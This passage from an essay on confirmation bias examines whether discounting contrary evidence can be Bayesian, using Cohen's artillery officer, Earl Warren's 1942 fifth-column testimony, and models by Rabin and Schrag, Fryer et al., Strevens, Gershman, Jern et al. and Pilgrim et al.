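Cohen can reply that his officer did not plan to reassess anything, and that each of his two sets of probabilities obeys conservation of expected evidence. In the second set, the officer begins at 99%, would go to 99.3% on seeing guns and goes to 98.5% on seeing none, and the weighted average of those is 99%. The theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time, so it counts against a plan to become more confident after either result, and against a known habit of doing so. Whether it also counts against an unforeseen change of mind depends on whether people are obliged to conditionalize, which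 philosophers usually argue about in terms of bets.

The reply is good for a single occasion but gets weaker with repetition. An officer who has found a reason to discount every missing indicator for a year can foresee discounting the next one too, and so can no longer call the reassessment a surprise.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

The best-known modern example dates from February 1942, when Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. President Roosevelt had just given the army the power to remove people from military areas. Warren wanted the army to be able to use that power regardless of citizenship, and most of his evidence was about Californians of Japanese descent. He feared that some of them belonged to a *fifth column*, a group inside a country that secretly works for its enemy.

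In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), Warren noted that there had been no sabotage in the state since the war began. He said many people thought this meant that the enemy had planned none for California, but he took it as "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him, perhaps more than anything else, that the sabotage to come was timed, as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been.

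The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the testimony as an example of bad reasoning in his book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, and Yudkowsky took the example from that book. Yudkowsky objects that if the lack of sabotage is evidence for a fifth column, then sabotage must be evidence against one. Warren probably would not have told the committee that sabotage made him less worried about a fifth column.

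The testimony has a better defence than this suggests, because Warren was thinking about more than one kind of fifth column. The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before an invasion, and Warren agreed. He added that scattered sabotage in the previous two months would have put the authorities on the alert and made a serious fifth-column attack impossible later. So there are three possibilities to compare. There may be no fifth column, there may be one that strikes whenever it can, or there may be one that is waiting for an invasion. With some invented figures:

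| Possibility | Prior | Chance of no sabotage so far | Posterior after no sabotage | Posterior after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 40% | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| One that strikes at once | 30% | 10% | 4% | 90% |
| One that waits | 30% | 90% | 39% | 10% |

The quiet raises the probability of a waiting fifth column from 30% to 39%, and sabotage would have lowered it to 10%. Warren's reasoning about timing therefore passes the test that Spee's accusers failed. He may instead have meant that *if* there is a fifth column, it is waiting. The quiet supports that claim more strongly, raising its probability from 50% to 90% on these figures. He could also reasonably have been more alarmed than before, since a waiting fifth column might do much more damage than a few saboteurs acting early.

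But the quiet also lowers the probability that there is any fifth column at all, from 60% to 43%. Warren was answering people who thought that no sabotage had been planned, and the evidence favoured them on that question. The quiet lowers this probability whatever figures are chosen, as long as saboteurs had some chance of acting by now and a state without a fifth column is at least as quiet as a state with one.

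Even the increase in the probability of a waiting fifth column depends on the priors. It occurs because the quiet nearly rules out saboteurs who would have struck at once, which shifts their probability to the remaining hypotheses. If the priors had been 5% for that group, 65% for no fifth column and 30% for a waiting one, the probability of a waiting one would have fallen to 29%. The defence therefore works only for someone who had seriously expected sabotage to occur before then.

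Warren's belief in a fifth column rested mainly on other grounds. He told the committee that the Axis powers had used such methods against every country they fought, and that anyone who assumed they had planned none for California was living in "a fool's paradise". He also had maps showing Japanese-owned or Japanese-occupied land near airfields and factories. These arguments may have been poor, but they don't depend on treating the lack of sabotage as evidence of saboteurs.

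Warren reasoned more like Spee's accusers on another point. He had asked roughly forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activity, and they all said no. Warren found this "almost unbelievable", since German and Italian residents often came forward. He cited it when asked whether anyone could tell who was loyal. He didn't mention that people with no plots to report would also have been silent.

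The officer can use the same defence. In Cohen's first assessment, when no guns appear, the probability of an attack *with no guns in view* rises from 18% to 69%, while the probability of an attack falls from 90% to 69%. The officer would be right to become much more confident that any attack will be a concealed one, but wrong to become more confident that there will be an attack.

### Counting a belief twice

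Psychologists who study biased interpretation don't condemn all of it. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that some biases break no rule of good reasoning. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, a study of views on the death penalty, reported that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their views at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. They thought it proper to judge the strength of a study partly by what one already believes, but they called it a "sin" to then use that judgment as further support for the same belief. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the same objection in *Human Inference* (1980).

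Rabin and Schrag (1999) give an example in *First Impressions Matter*. A student writes an unclear answer in an exam. The teacher knows that this student usually understands the material and reasonably reads the answer as correct. A weaker student writes much the same answer and gets a lower grade, which may also be reasonable. But the teacher can't then treat the difference in grades as new evidence that the first student is better, because that difference came entirely from what the teacher already thought.

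In the officer's case, suppose a blurred photograph shows shapes that could be guns or farm machinery, and that it would look the same whether or not an attack was coming. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so confidence in the attack should stay at 90%. The officer reasons that the shapes are probably guns, because an attack is probable and attackers bring guns. That reasoning is sound, but the officer then records a sighting of artillery. In Cohen's first assessment, a real sighting has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Counting the photograph as a real sighting therefore raises the officer's odds from 9 to 36, and confidence from 90% to 97.3%.

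The extra confidence came from writing down "guns", which rounded a 74% probability up to 100%. If the photograph is uninformative, the officer still thinks there is a 74% chance that the guns are there, in which case an attack is 97.3% probable, and a 26% chance that they aren't, in which case it is 69.2% probable. The weighted average is still 90%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

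A second officer who starts out only 10% confident of an attack would think the same photograph shows farm machinery. That officer would count it as a failure to find guns, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and drop to 2.7%. The two officers would then disagree more than they did before, even though the photograph is uninformative.

Double counting is also possible when a person only discounts. Suppose the officer is 90% confident of an attack when an informant reports that none is coming. The officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the informant knows the enemy's plans and reports them truthfully, and a 20% chance that the informant is guessing, as if by tossing a coin. The probability of this report is 10% if an attack is coming and 90% if it isn't, so the officer's confidence should fall to 50%.

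The report also lowers the probability that the informant knows the plans, from 80% to 44%. Lord and colleagues allow this kind of inference, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Cohen was right that people may judge a source partly by what it reports. However, the officer can't then reweigh the report as if the informant had only a 44% chance of knowing the plans to begin with. That would leave confidence in the attack at 78%, because it would count the officer's belief in an attack twice, once as the prior and again through the lower opinion of the informant. The correct figure of 50% already allows for all the doubt that the report creates about the informant.

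Cohen's officer may have made this mistake in reassessing the trucks. If a second look at the radar showed signs of a military convoy, that would be new evidence. But if the officer thinks the trucks must be military because an attack is on the way, the belief in the attack is supporting itself.

Lord and colleagues suggest, in a passage that Rabin and Schrag quote, that people may sometimes even treat the flaws in contrary research as a sign that their own view is correct. They would then be reading disconfirming evidence as confirming. This could be sound in unusual circumstances, for example if able opponents had searched for years and would have found better evidence if there were any. But a badly designed study is usually not evidence either way.

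When this happens repeatedly, a person can build an impressive record of confirmation from very little evidence. Rabin and Schrag retell a story by the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had not seen the child but immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become "thousand-and-one-fold". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the ones before it and then counted it as further support.

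### A model of misread evidence

Rabin and Schrag worked out what would happen to someone who kept doing this indefinitely. In their model, exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. An agent starts out thinking them equally probable and then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, greater than one half.

The bias begins once the agent favours one of the hypotheses. When a signal points the other way, the agent misreads it with probability *q* and thinks it supports the favoured hypothesis. The agent reads supporting signals correctly, and reads every signal correctly when the two hypotheses seem equally likely. The agent doesn't know about the misreading and applies Bayes' rule to the signals as perceived. If the agent thinks that *m* signals have favoured A and *n* have favoured B, the odds on A are:

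$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{m-n}$$

Suppose θ is 0.75, so each signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. After one signal for A, the agent is 75% confident of A. If the next signal is for B, the two should cancel and confidence should return to 50%. But with probability *q*, the agent perceives it as a second signal for A and becomes 90% confident of A.

To measure how far the bias misleads the agent, Rabin and Schrag imagine an observer who knows about the bias and how many signals of each kind the agent has perceived. After the first signal, this observer is always less confident of the agent's favoured hypothesis than the agent is. The agent is therefore overconfident on average, though the order of the signals matters. Suppose that *q* is 0.5 and the agent perceives three signals for A followed by two for B. The agent is then 75% confident of A. Both signals for B must be genuine,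 because the agent was leaning towards A when they arrived, but the second and third signals for A may be misreadings. For an observer who also knows the order, the probability of A is only 40% by Rabin and Schrag's formula.

If the agent instead perceives two signals for B and then three for A, the formula gives 87%, higher than the agent's 75%. Someone who has recently changed sides has probably overlooked earlier evidence for their new view, so they tend to be *under*confident in it.

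The model has some odd consequences when the bias is severe. If *q* is 0.95 and five of seven perceived signals favour A, the agent is 96% confident in A. An observer who knows the count but not the order would give A a probability of about 38%, slightly lower than if only four signals had favoured it. Most of the five probably reflect the influence of the first, while the two contrary signals were probably read correctly. Such cases are rare, because an agent this biased seldom perceives mixed evidence. With these values and seven signals, the agent ends up with a probably false belief in just over 0.5% of cases.

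Wrong beliefs are much more common when the signals are weak and the bias is moderate. If θ is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, there is a 27% chance that after 50 signals the observer would think the agent's favoured hypothesis was probably false. The agent still favours the true hypothesis more often than not, however strong the bias.

An unbiased person who kept receiving signals would eventually become almost certain of the truth. The biased agent may become almost certain of a falsehood. Suppose that the agent favours the wrong hypothesis. A signal will seem to support it either if the signal is genuinely misleading, with probability 1 − θ, or if the signal is correct and the agent misreads it, with probability *q*θ. When these add up to more than one half, the agent's confidence in the wrong hypothesis tends to grow. This happens when:

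$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

Below this threshold, an agent who favours the wrong hypothesis always abandons it in the end. Above it, the agent may never do so. Rabin and Schrag calculated the probability of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis after unlimited evidence:

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal (*q*) | Signals correct 60% of the time | Signals correct 67% of the time | Signals correct 75% of the time |
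|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

These figures assume an agent who starts with no opinion. An agent who starts with a mistaken one does worse. If the agent begins 60% confident of the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are correct only 55% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary ones, the chance of never recovering is nearly 80%.

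Rabin and Schrag chose the values of *q* for illustration, so the table can't show how often real people become certain of something false. It does show that more evidence won't reliably correct a false belief if the bias is strong enough relative to the quality of the evidence. The model also makes the strong assumption that people read clear evidence as supporting the opposite conclusion. An officer looking at an empty gun line, for example, is unlikely to see guns in it. Rabin and Schrag think the results would be similar if the agent merely overlooked some of the contrary signals, which is easier to believe.

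### A model of ambiguous evidence

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) presents a later model in which the agent reads clear evidence correctly. Some signals favour A, some favour B, and some are ambiguous. The ambiguous ones are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so a person with a perfect memory would ignore them. The agent in the model has a limited memory. It interprets each ambiguous signal as favouring whichever hypothesis currently seems more likely, as the officer did with the blurred photograph, then remembers only the interpretation and updates on that. The economists call this "double updating".

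They work through an example in which A is true and each clear signal is correct two-thirds of the time, giving it a likelihood ratio of 2. One agent starts out 75% confident of A and the other 25% confident. Both receive the same series: A, ambiguous, no signal, ambiguous, B, A, ambiguous, A. Three clear signals favour A and one favours B, so both agents should become more confident of A.

| Agent | Confidence in A at the start | After the series, ignoring ambiguous signals | After the series, with double updating |
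|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| Second | 25% | 57% | 14% |

The second agent should have changed sides but instead became more confident of the wrong hypothesis. It read every clear signal correctly. After the first, which favoured A, its confidence in A correctly rose from 25% to 40%. After the ambiguous signal that followed, its confidence fell back to 25%.

Fryer and colleagues show that an agent like this may become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis if ambiguous signals are common enough. If *p* is the probability that a clear signal is correct, and π is the proportion of signals that are ambiguous, the condition is:

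$$\pi > \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{p}$$

In the example, *p* is two-thirds, so more than a quarter of the signals must be ambiguous, and half are. Above the threshold, two agents who start on opposite sides and see identical evidence may each become certain that the other is wrong. This becomes more likely as the evidence becomes more ambiguous.

The formula is the same as Rabin and Schrag's, with different letters. If an ambiguous signal would have counted against the agent's belief but the agent interprets it as support, the effect is the same as if the agent had misread a contrary signal. This makes the earlier result more plausible, because *q* can measure how much of people's evidence is unclear rather than how often they mistake evidence for its opposite.

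Fryer and colleagues also have a version of the model for evidence that comes as a quantity. The agent first adjusts each new observation towards the current estimate and then averages the adjusted figure into the estimate. Suppose the officer expects 100 trucks a day, gives that estimate the same weight as one day's count, and then counts exactly 200 every day. An unbiased estimate would approach 200. With double updating, the estimate moves to 125 after the first day and never passes 150. In this version the agent always ends up with a wrong estimate, biased towards the starting opinion and the earliest observations.

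Fryer and colleagues' model also provides a partial defence of the agent. Someone who has to act on each signal as it arrives must interpret the ambiguous ones somehow, and using their current belief to do so is close to the best policy if they care mainly about the near future. A more patient person does better by interpreting ambiguous signals at random for a long time, so that they cancel out, and relying on belief only after the clear signals have had time to settle the question.

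An agent with a better memory could keep both the evidence and its interpretation. The harm comes entirely from storing the interpretation as though it were the evidence, the second of the two steps that Lord and colleagues described. An officer who must decide immediately may treat the shapes in a photograph as guns, but the log should still record that the photograph was blurred, so that nobody later counts it as a sighting.

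## Bayesian models that include the assumptions

When a log describes a blurred photograph as blurred, the officer still has to work out what the photograph means, and that depends on auxiliary assumptions. Cohen conceded that a Bayesian could in principle assign each assumption a probability in advance, but thought this impractical. Many philosophers and psychologists build such models anyway. They think much apparent bias is ordinary updating by people who are considering more than their critics supposed.

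### When contrary evidence can confirm

If an observation E depends on an auxiliary assumption as well as on the hypothesis H, its probability given H is an average:

$$P(E \mid H) = \sum_{A} P(E \mid H, A)\,P(A \mid H)$$

Here A ranges over the alternatives, such as "the guns are camouflaged" and "the guns are in the open", each weighted by its probability if H is true. E supports H only if this sum exceeds P(E | not-H), which is a similar average weighted by P(A | not-H).

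The weights are the ones the person had before the observation. An assumption that would make seeing no guns certain therefore does little to support the officer's forecast if it was improbable beforehand. It also does little if it is just as probable without an attack, because it then raises both averages. Assumptions help most when the hypothesis makes them likely. Suppose the enemy camouflages its guns 90% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. If the guns are camouflaged, an officer would see none 95% of the time before an attack and 100% of the time otherwise. If they are in the open, the officer would see none 10% of the time before an attack and 30% of the time otherwise. Seeing nothing is therefore less probable before an attack, with or without camouflage. But the averages are 86.5% with an attack and 37% without one, so seeing nothing is good evidence that an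 attack is coming.

Cohen's own case is less favourable to the officer. The officer first put the chance of seeing no guns before an attack at 20%. Part of that could come from the possibility that the enemy plans a surprise attack (plan U), with no opening barrage and so no artillery at the front. Suppose he gives U a probability of 15% if an attack is coming, and is certain that he would see no guns under U. The chance of seeing no guns before an attack without surprise must then be about 5.9%, since 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.2. This keeps Cohen's figures and makes one assumption explicit.

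| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing no guns | After seeing guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with surprise | 13.5% | 52% | 0% |
| Attack without surprise | 76.5% | 17% | 97% |
| No attack | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Any attack | 90% | 69% | 97% |

When no guns appear, one version of the officer's theory becomes almost four times as probable, while the theory as a whole falls from 90% to 69%. (Warren's waiting fifth column gained in the same way.)

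The forecast now also depends heavily on U. If the officer learns from a good source that the enemy has no plan for a surprise, the probability of an attack should drop to 36%. Before anyone looked for guns, the same news would have lowered it only to 88%.

For the missing guns to raise the probability of an attack, the sum would have to exceed 0.8, the probability of seeing no guns if no attack is coming. Before looking, the officer would have needed to believe that any attack had at least a 79% chance of being a surprise. Some officers might have good grounds for that belief, but they would also have to accept that seeing guns move up to the front would lower the probability of an attack.

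### Sharing the blame for a failed prediction

The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out in 2001 how a failed prediction should affect a hypothesis *h* that a scientist had joined to an auxiliary *a*. He supposed that *h* and *a* together rule out what was observed, and that the observation bears on *h* only by showing that the two aren't both true. The new probability of *h* is then:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = P(h)\,\frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

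The formula is simpler in odds form. The new odds on *h* are the old odds multiplied by 1 − P(*a* | *h*). This factor is never above 1, so the failure never makes *h* more probable. It leaves the probability of *h* unchanged if *a* had no chance of being true given *h*, or if *h* was already certain.

Suppose an astronomer is 90% sure of Newton's mechanics and 50% sure that there are only seven planets, and regards the two questions as independent. Uranus then strays from the orbit that the mechanics and seven planets together predict. By Strevens's formula, the astronomer's confidence in the mechanics falls only to 82%, while confidence in seven planets falls to 9%. If the astronomer had been 90% sure of both, confidence in each would fall to 47%.

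A strong prior protects a hypothesis here by raising its starting odds, without weakening the evidence. A second astronomer who agreed about the planets but was only 50% sure of the mechanics would also have to halve the odds, and would end at 33%, below the first only because of the lower starting point. Someone who gives the failure less weight *because* they are confident of the theory is mistakenly counting that belief twice.

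Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. The formula gives the full effect on *h* only if the observation is exactly as probable when *h* is true and *a* is false as when *h* is false. Strevens replied that they had misread him. He had meant the formula to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting *h* and *a* jointly, and had not claimed that this was the whole effect.

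The reply is fair, but the other part matters for reversal. The complete condition is that *h* gains if

$$P(E \mid h, \text{not-}a)\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid h)\bigr) > P(E \mid \text{not-}h)$$

Suppose that the exact path of Uranus had a probability of 10% under Newton's mechanics with an eighth planet and 1% if the mechanics was false, and that the chance of an eighth planet was one half. The path would then be five times as probable if the mechanics was true as if it was false (0.05/0.01). An observation that refuted the combination of Newton's mechanics and seven planets would have been good evidence for the mechanics. So "*h* never gains" is true of the part that Strevens isolated, but a failed prediction can still support the hypothesis behind it. This requires an observation that is surprising on every rival view, unlike the absence of guns in a quiet sector.

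### When a central belief is protected

In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) uses Strevens's formula to explain why people hold on to beliefs so firmly. He argues that a perfectly rational person would resist disconfirmation if they were confident of the central belief relative to the auxiliaries and had other auxiliaries available that made the awkward observation highly probable. He calls the second condition the *consistency assumption*. In its strict form, every alternative auxiliary with nonzero probability predicts the observation with certainty.

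Gershman thinks people's everyday theories come close to this because they are *sparse* and *deterministic*. In a sparse theory, only a few explanations have much probability. When Perfors and Navarro asked people to think up concepts that apply to numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as "prime numbers", 83% of the concepts included a fifth of the numbers or fewer. In a deterministic theory, causes nearly always produce their effects. Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, and the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that it worked by chance. The support for sparseness is less consistent, and Gershman cites one experiment that found a preference for determinism but not for sparseness.

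The step from these habits to the consistency assumption is doubtful. Gershman's derivation starts with a sparse prior and uses the observation to eliminate the auxiliaries that fail to predict it. It then treats the observation as certain given those that remain, so the theory gets credit for predicting a result that was already used to select the auxiliaries. The general condition requires the weights from before the observation. Suppose there are ten alternatives to *a*, all equally probable beforehand, and only two would produce the anomaly. Even if we believe that just one of the ten is true, we don't know which, so the probability of the anomaly given *h* without *a* is 20% rather than 100%. If the anomaly was bound to occur with *h* false, the astronomer who would have kept 82% confidence in the mechanics is left with 47%.

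Protecting a belief is therefore sound when people had reason to expect that kind of excuse before they needed it. When physicists heard of neutrinos travelling faster than light, they suspected the detectors. They knew that detectors sometimes fail, and these did turn out to be faulty. Gershman notes that a new auxiliary hypothesis matters only if it has appreciable probability, and that "ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses that have a low prior but fit the data well.

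Gershman also holds that changing the auxiliary hypotheses can turn disconfirmation into confirmation, and gives Neptune as an example. His formula doesn't allow this, since it always lowers the probability of the central hypothesis or leaves it unchanged. The later sighting of Neptune most clearly confirmed Newton's mechanics. By the same reasoning, the failure to establish that Vulcan existed should have counted against the explanation that required it.

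### People who move apart on the same evidence

The models so far concern one person, but psychologists have more often studied *belief polarization*, in which two people with opposed views see the same evidence and each becomes surer of their own. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that this was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp proved that this claim is true of some cases but not others.

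Their simplest example is a chess game left unfinished in a lounge. Alice and Bob both see that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing White and concludes that Jones is stronger. If Smith is the stronger player, the position is more probable under Alice's assumption about who has White and less probable under Bob's.

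Jern and colleagues make the problem harder by considering people who agree on how the factors in a situation depend on each other and differ only in their starting probabilities. They represent the dependencies as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. In some networks, background facts affect the evidence only through the hypothesis. For example, two doctors may disagree about how common two diseases are, but if they agree on how often each disease produces a positive test, they must agree on which one a positive test favours, so their opinions can only move in the same direction.

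Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence when that evidence also depends on some background fact. In another of Jern and colleagues' examples, a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2, and high cholesterol is most likely either with Disease 1 and low blood sugar or with Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Suppose its probability is 80% in those two cases and 20% in the other two. Doctor A is 60% confident of Disease 1 and 80% confident that the patient's blood sugar is low. Doctor B is 60% confident of Disease 2 and 80% confident that it is high. For A, a high cholesterol reading has a probability of 68% if the patient has Disease 1 and 32% if the patient has Disease 2, so A's confidence in Disease 1 rises to 76%. For B, these two probabilities are reversed, and B's confidence in Disease 2 rises to 76%.

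The same networks also allow two people to move *towards* each other from opposite sides. Any structure that permits this convergence also permits divergence, so Jern and colleagues reject the common opinion that only the convergence can be rational. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found polarization relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered, although this is little evidence of how common it is among people who reason well.

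They apply the idea to the death-penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents read one study on each side and moved further apart. Suppose people on both sides think that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. A supporter might then think that a researcher would report a deterrent effect 40% of the time if there was one and 10% if there wasn't. The favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and the unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Together the studies multiply the supporter's odds by 2.7, which raises their confidence in deterrence from 70% to 86%. An opponent who thinks the experts are biased the other way goes from 30% to 14%.

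With these figures, each person still counts the contrary study as evidence against their view, but gives it less weight than the supporting study. Most of the evidence on polarization comes from similar cases, in which people see material on both sides. This was true of six of the eight earlier studies that Jern and colleagues discuss, while the other two gave people a single item.

Different background beliefs can't justify every kind of polarization. The doctors agree on how probable the reading is for each combination of disease and blood sugar, so the reading must shift the odds between any two combinations by the same factor for both doctors, even as they move apart on the disease. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can drive Bayesians apart on every issue considered separately, but that stronger kinds of polarization, which go beyond beliefs about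 single issues, are inconsistent with Bayesian updating. *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn in which people who share both a network and their evidence still polarize, and suggests that they might resolve the disagreement by first agreeing on the background beliefs.

A more serious limit is conservation of expected evidence, which still applies when the model includes the assumptions. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that standard Bayesian models make *predictable* polarization irrational whatever a person's background beliefs. The supporter who goes from 70% to 86% after reading one study on each side must have expected that other pairs of results would lower their confidence. Dorst thinks that people's opinions often move in ways they could have predicted. He defends much of this movement as rational, but only by giving up some of the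 standard Bayesian assumptions.

### Reliable, unreliable and lying sources

The auxiliary assumption people most often need is about how reliable their source is. In *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a friend in Berkeley reporting that a coyote has walked past her house. He would believe her. If the same friend reported a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He seems to be accepting evidence that fits his beliefs and rejecting evidence that doesn't, yet nobody would call him biased.

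Suppose the friend would report either animal 90% of the time if it had walked past, and 0.1% of the time if it hadn't. Both reports then have a likelihood ratio of 900. If coyotes pass the house on one day in twenty, the report makes a coyote 98% probable. If the prior for a polar bear is one in a million, the report raises it to about one in 1,100. On these figures, the two reports have equal weight and only the priors differ. Alexander therefore isn't discounting the polar bear report at all, though he describes the update as heavily discounting the evidence and shifting the prior slightly.

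Alexander concludes that a person who rejects all evidence for vaccines is trying to reason normally but failing, because they have too strong a prior on something false and give new evidence too little weight. One of his readers objected that this explains only a fraction of confirmation bias, which seems right. A polar bear remains improbable after one report, but the reports should add up, and someone who is just as sure there are no polar bears about after the tenth independent sighting is no longer reasoning like Alexander. His friend's report also couldn't make him *more* certain that there are none unless he thought she was trying to deceive him.

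If he did think so, reversal would be coherent. Suppose an informant tells the officer that no attack is coming. The officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the informant is a double agent who always reports the opposite of the truth, and a 30% chance that the informant is honest and well informed. The probability of this report is then 70% if an attack is coming and 30% if it isn't, so the officer's confidence that an attack is coming should rise from 90% to 95%. To be consistent, he would also have to lower his confidence to 79% if the informant reported that an attack was coming.

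People who dismiss a hostile newspaper or an opposing expert would usually still count an admission from that source as support for their own view, and rightly, because a partisan's admission is unexpected. But then they must think of the source as slanted rather than as a reliable liar. If a newspaper would deny a scandal whether or not it happened, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way, so a reader is justified in ignoring it. To count the denial as evidence of the scandal, the reader has to think the newspaper is more likely to deny a scandal that happened than one that didn't.

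*Scientific Polarization* (2017) compares these two responses in a model of scientists who trust one another less the further apart their beliefs are. Some ignore evidence from colleagues they distrust. Others "anti-update", meaning that the report makes them think the reported result *less* likely to have occurred. In the artillery case, the officer initially puts the chance that no guns are in view at 26%. If a distrusted ally reports that there are none and the officer ignores it, both that figure and the officer's 90% confidence in an attack stay the same. If the officer takes the ally for a liar and cuts the figure to 10%, confidence in an attack rises to 94%. The arithmetic is correct, but disagreement alone is a poor reason to think the ally is lying.

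### Forgetting what a judgment depended on

Even a person who starts with reasonable views about a source can go wrong if they don't remember how their beliefs are connected. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) describe a model of this, called BIASR, in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*. A source is either reliable and reports the truth 75% of the time, or unreliable and reports it 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. After each report, a person uses Bayes' rule to revise both their belief in the hypothesis and their trust in the source.

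In their example, Alice is fairly sure that vaccines are dangerous, and Chris tells her that they are safe. Suppose she starts out 80% confident of the danger and 50% confident that Chris is reliable. After his first report, she correctly lowers these figures to 71% and 41%.

However, her two beliefs are now linked. Chris is probably reliable if vaccines are safe and probably unreliable if they are dangerous. The probability that vaccines are safe *and* Chris is reliable is 18%. If Alice remembers only the two separate probabilities and multiplies them as though they were independent, she gets 12%, so when Chris speaks again, she gives too little weight to the possibility that he has been right all along. Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people forget in this way after every report.

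They have good reason to expect people to take such shortcuts. A person with 300 yes-or-no beliefs who kept track of every dependency would need a probability for each of about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Treating the beliefs as separate requires only 600 numbers. Cohen made much the same practical objection to complex Bayesian models, but he thought it excused people from the calculation, whereas here the shortcut has a predictable drawback.

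The error is small at first and depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose one source gives five reports in favour of a hypothesis and then a different source gives five against it. A full Bayesian who initially trusts both sources equally returns to exactly their original confidence in the hypothesis. With Pilgrim and colleagues' values, two people who forget the links and start at 80% and 20% confidence end at 97% and 13% after seeing the same reports. These two initially differ only about the hypothesis, whereas people in Jern and colleagues' examples needed different background beliefs to move apart.

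A variation of the model produces reversal. Pilgrim and colleagues let unreliable sources be worse than chance, so that they are right only 35% of the time. A contrary report then supports the hypothesis once the person's trust in the source falls below 37.5%. The result of a series of contrary reports, for someone who starts with 80% confidence and even trust, is as follows:

| Contrary reports | Confidence with the links remembered | Confidence with the links forgotten |
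|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 77% | 77% |
| Two | 74% | 77% |
| Three | 71% | 79% |
| Four | 69% | 84% |

The person who forgets the links lowers their trust in the source after the first report, then judges the next report with that lower trust. They soon take the source for a liar, so each criticism of the hypothesis strengthens their belief in it. Someone who remembered the links would see that the source looks like a liar only if they assume the hypothesis is true.

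Pilgrim and colleagues compare this with a simulated election that David Redlawsk ran in 2002. People who evaluated information as it came in liked their preferred candidate *more* after reading something negative, while people he had encouraged to remember the information for later liked the candidate less. The model fits this pattern. But Redlawsk had also told the second group that they would have to justify their choice, and he thought this made them try harder to be accurate, so the experiment can't distinguish his explanation from the model's.

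### Whether any behaviour would refute the models

Several psychologists have since raised Cohen's objection that some Bayesian model will fit almost any behaviour. Spee's accusers, for example, could perhaps claim a belief about the devil that would make each of their inferences sound.

Gershman agrees that people can abuse the models in this way, but replies that the models' real predictions concern how beliefs change. Once an experimenter has measured or fixed a person's prior and likelihoods, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior, and a different answer refutes the model. In the many tests of this sort, people typically use both the prior and the evidence but don't combine them quite as the rule requires. Gershman admits that nobody had yet systematically tested his own account of auxiliaries, and leaves open whether people are rational in the way it describes.

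Some experiments set the assumptions. In one that Gershman ran with Dorfman and others, people chose between mines that yielded gold or rocks. In one condition, they knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly put gold in a mine, and in another, that a bandit sometimes put in rocks. Finding rocks is better evidence about a mine when nobody could have planted them. People learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, as the Bayesian analysis predicted, though they also generally tended to learn more from good outcomes.

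In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues, this time with 314 American adults. Participants had to decide which of four invented diseases a patient had. Two were of an "allozedic" type and two of a "hypozedic" type. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, then conflicting results from two tests that were each correct 70% of the time. In the condition designed to polarize participants, the results named one disease of each type, which made the other two unlikely. Of the two named diseases, the chart showed one as much more common to half of the participants and the other as much more common to the rest. An ideal reasoner's confidence in the type that was more common at the start would have risen from 65% to 83%.

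Of the people in this condition, 44.8% became more confident, compared with 30.5% of a control group whose test results should have changed nothing. The model predicted this direction, but the average change was hardly different from the control group's, so people polarized much less than they should have. The best-fitting model described a reasoner who can hold only two possibilities in mind at a time. This result is a problem for explanations of polarization as ideal reasoning, and it answers the objection that no behaviour could count against a Bayesian model.

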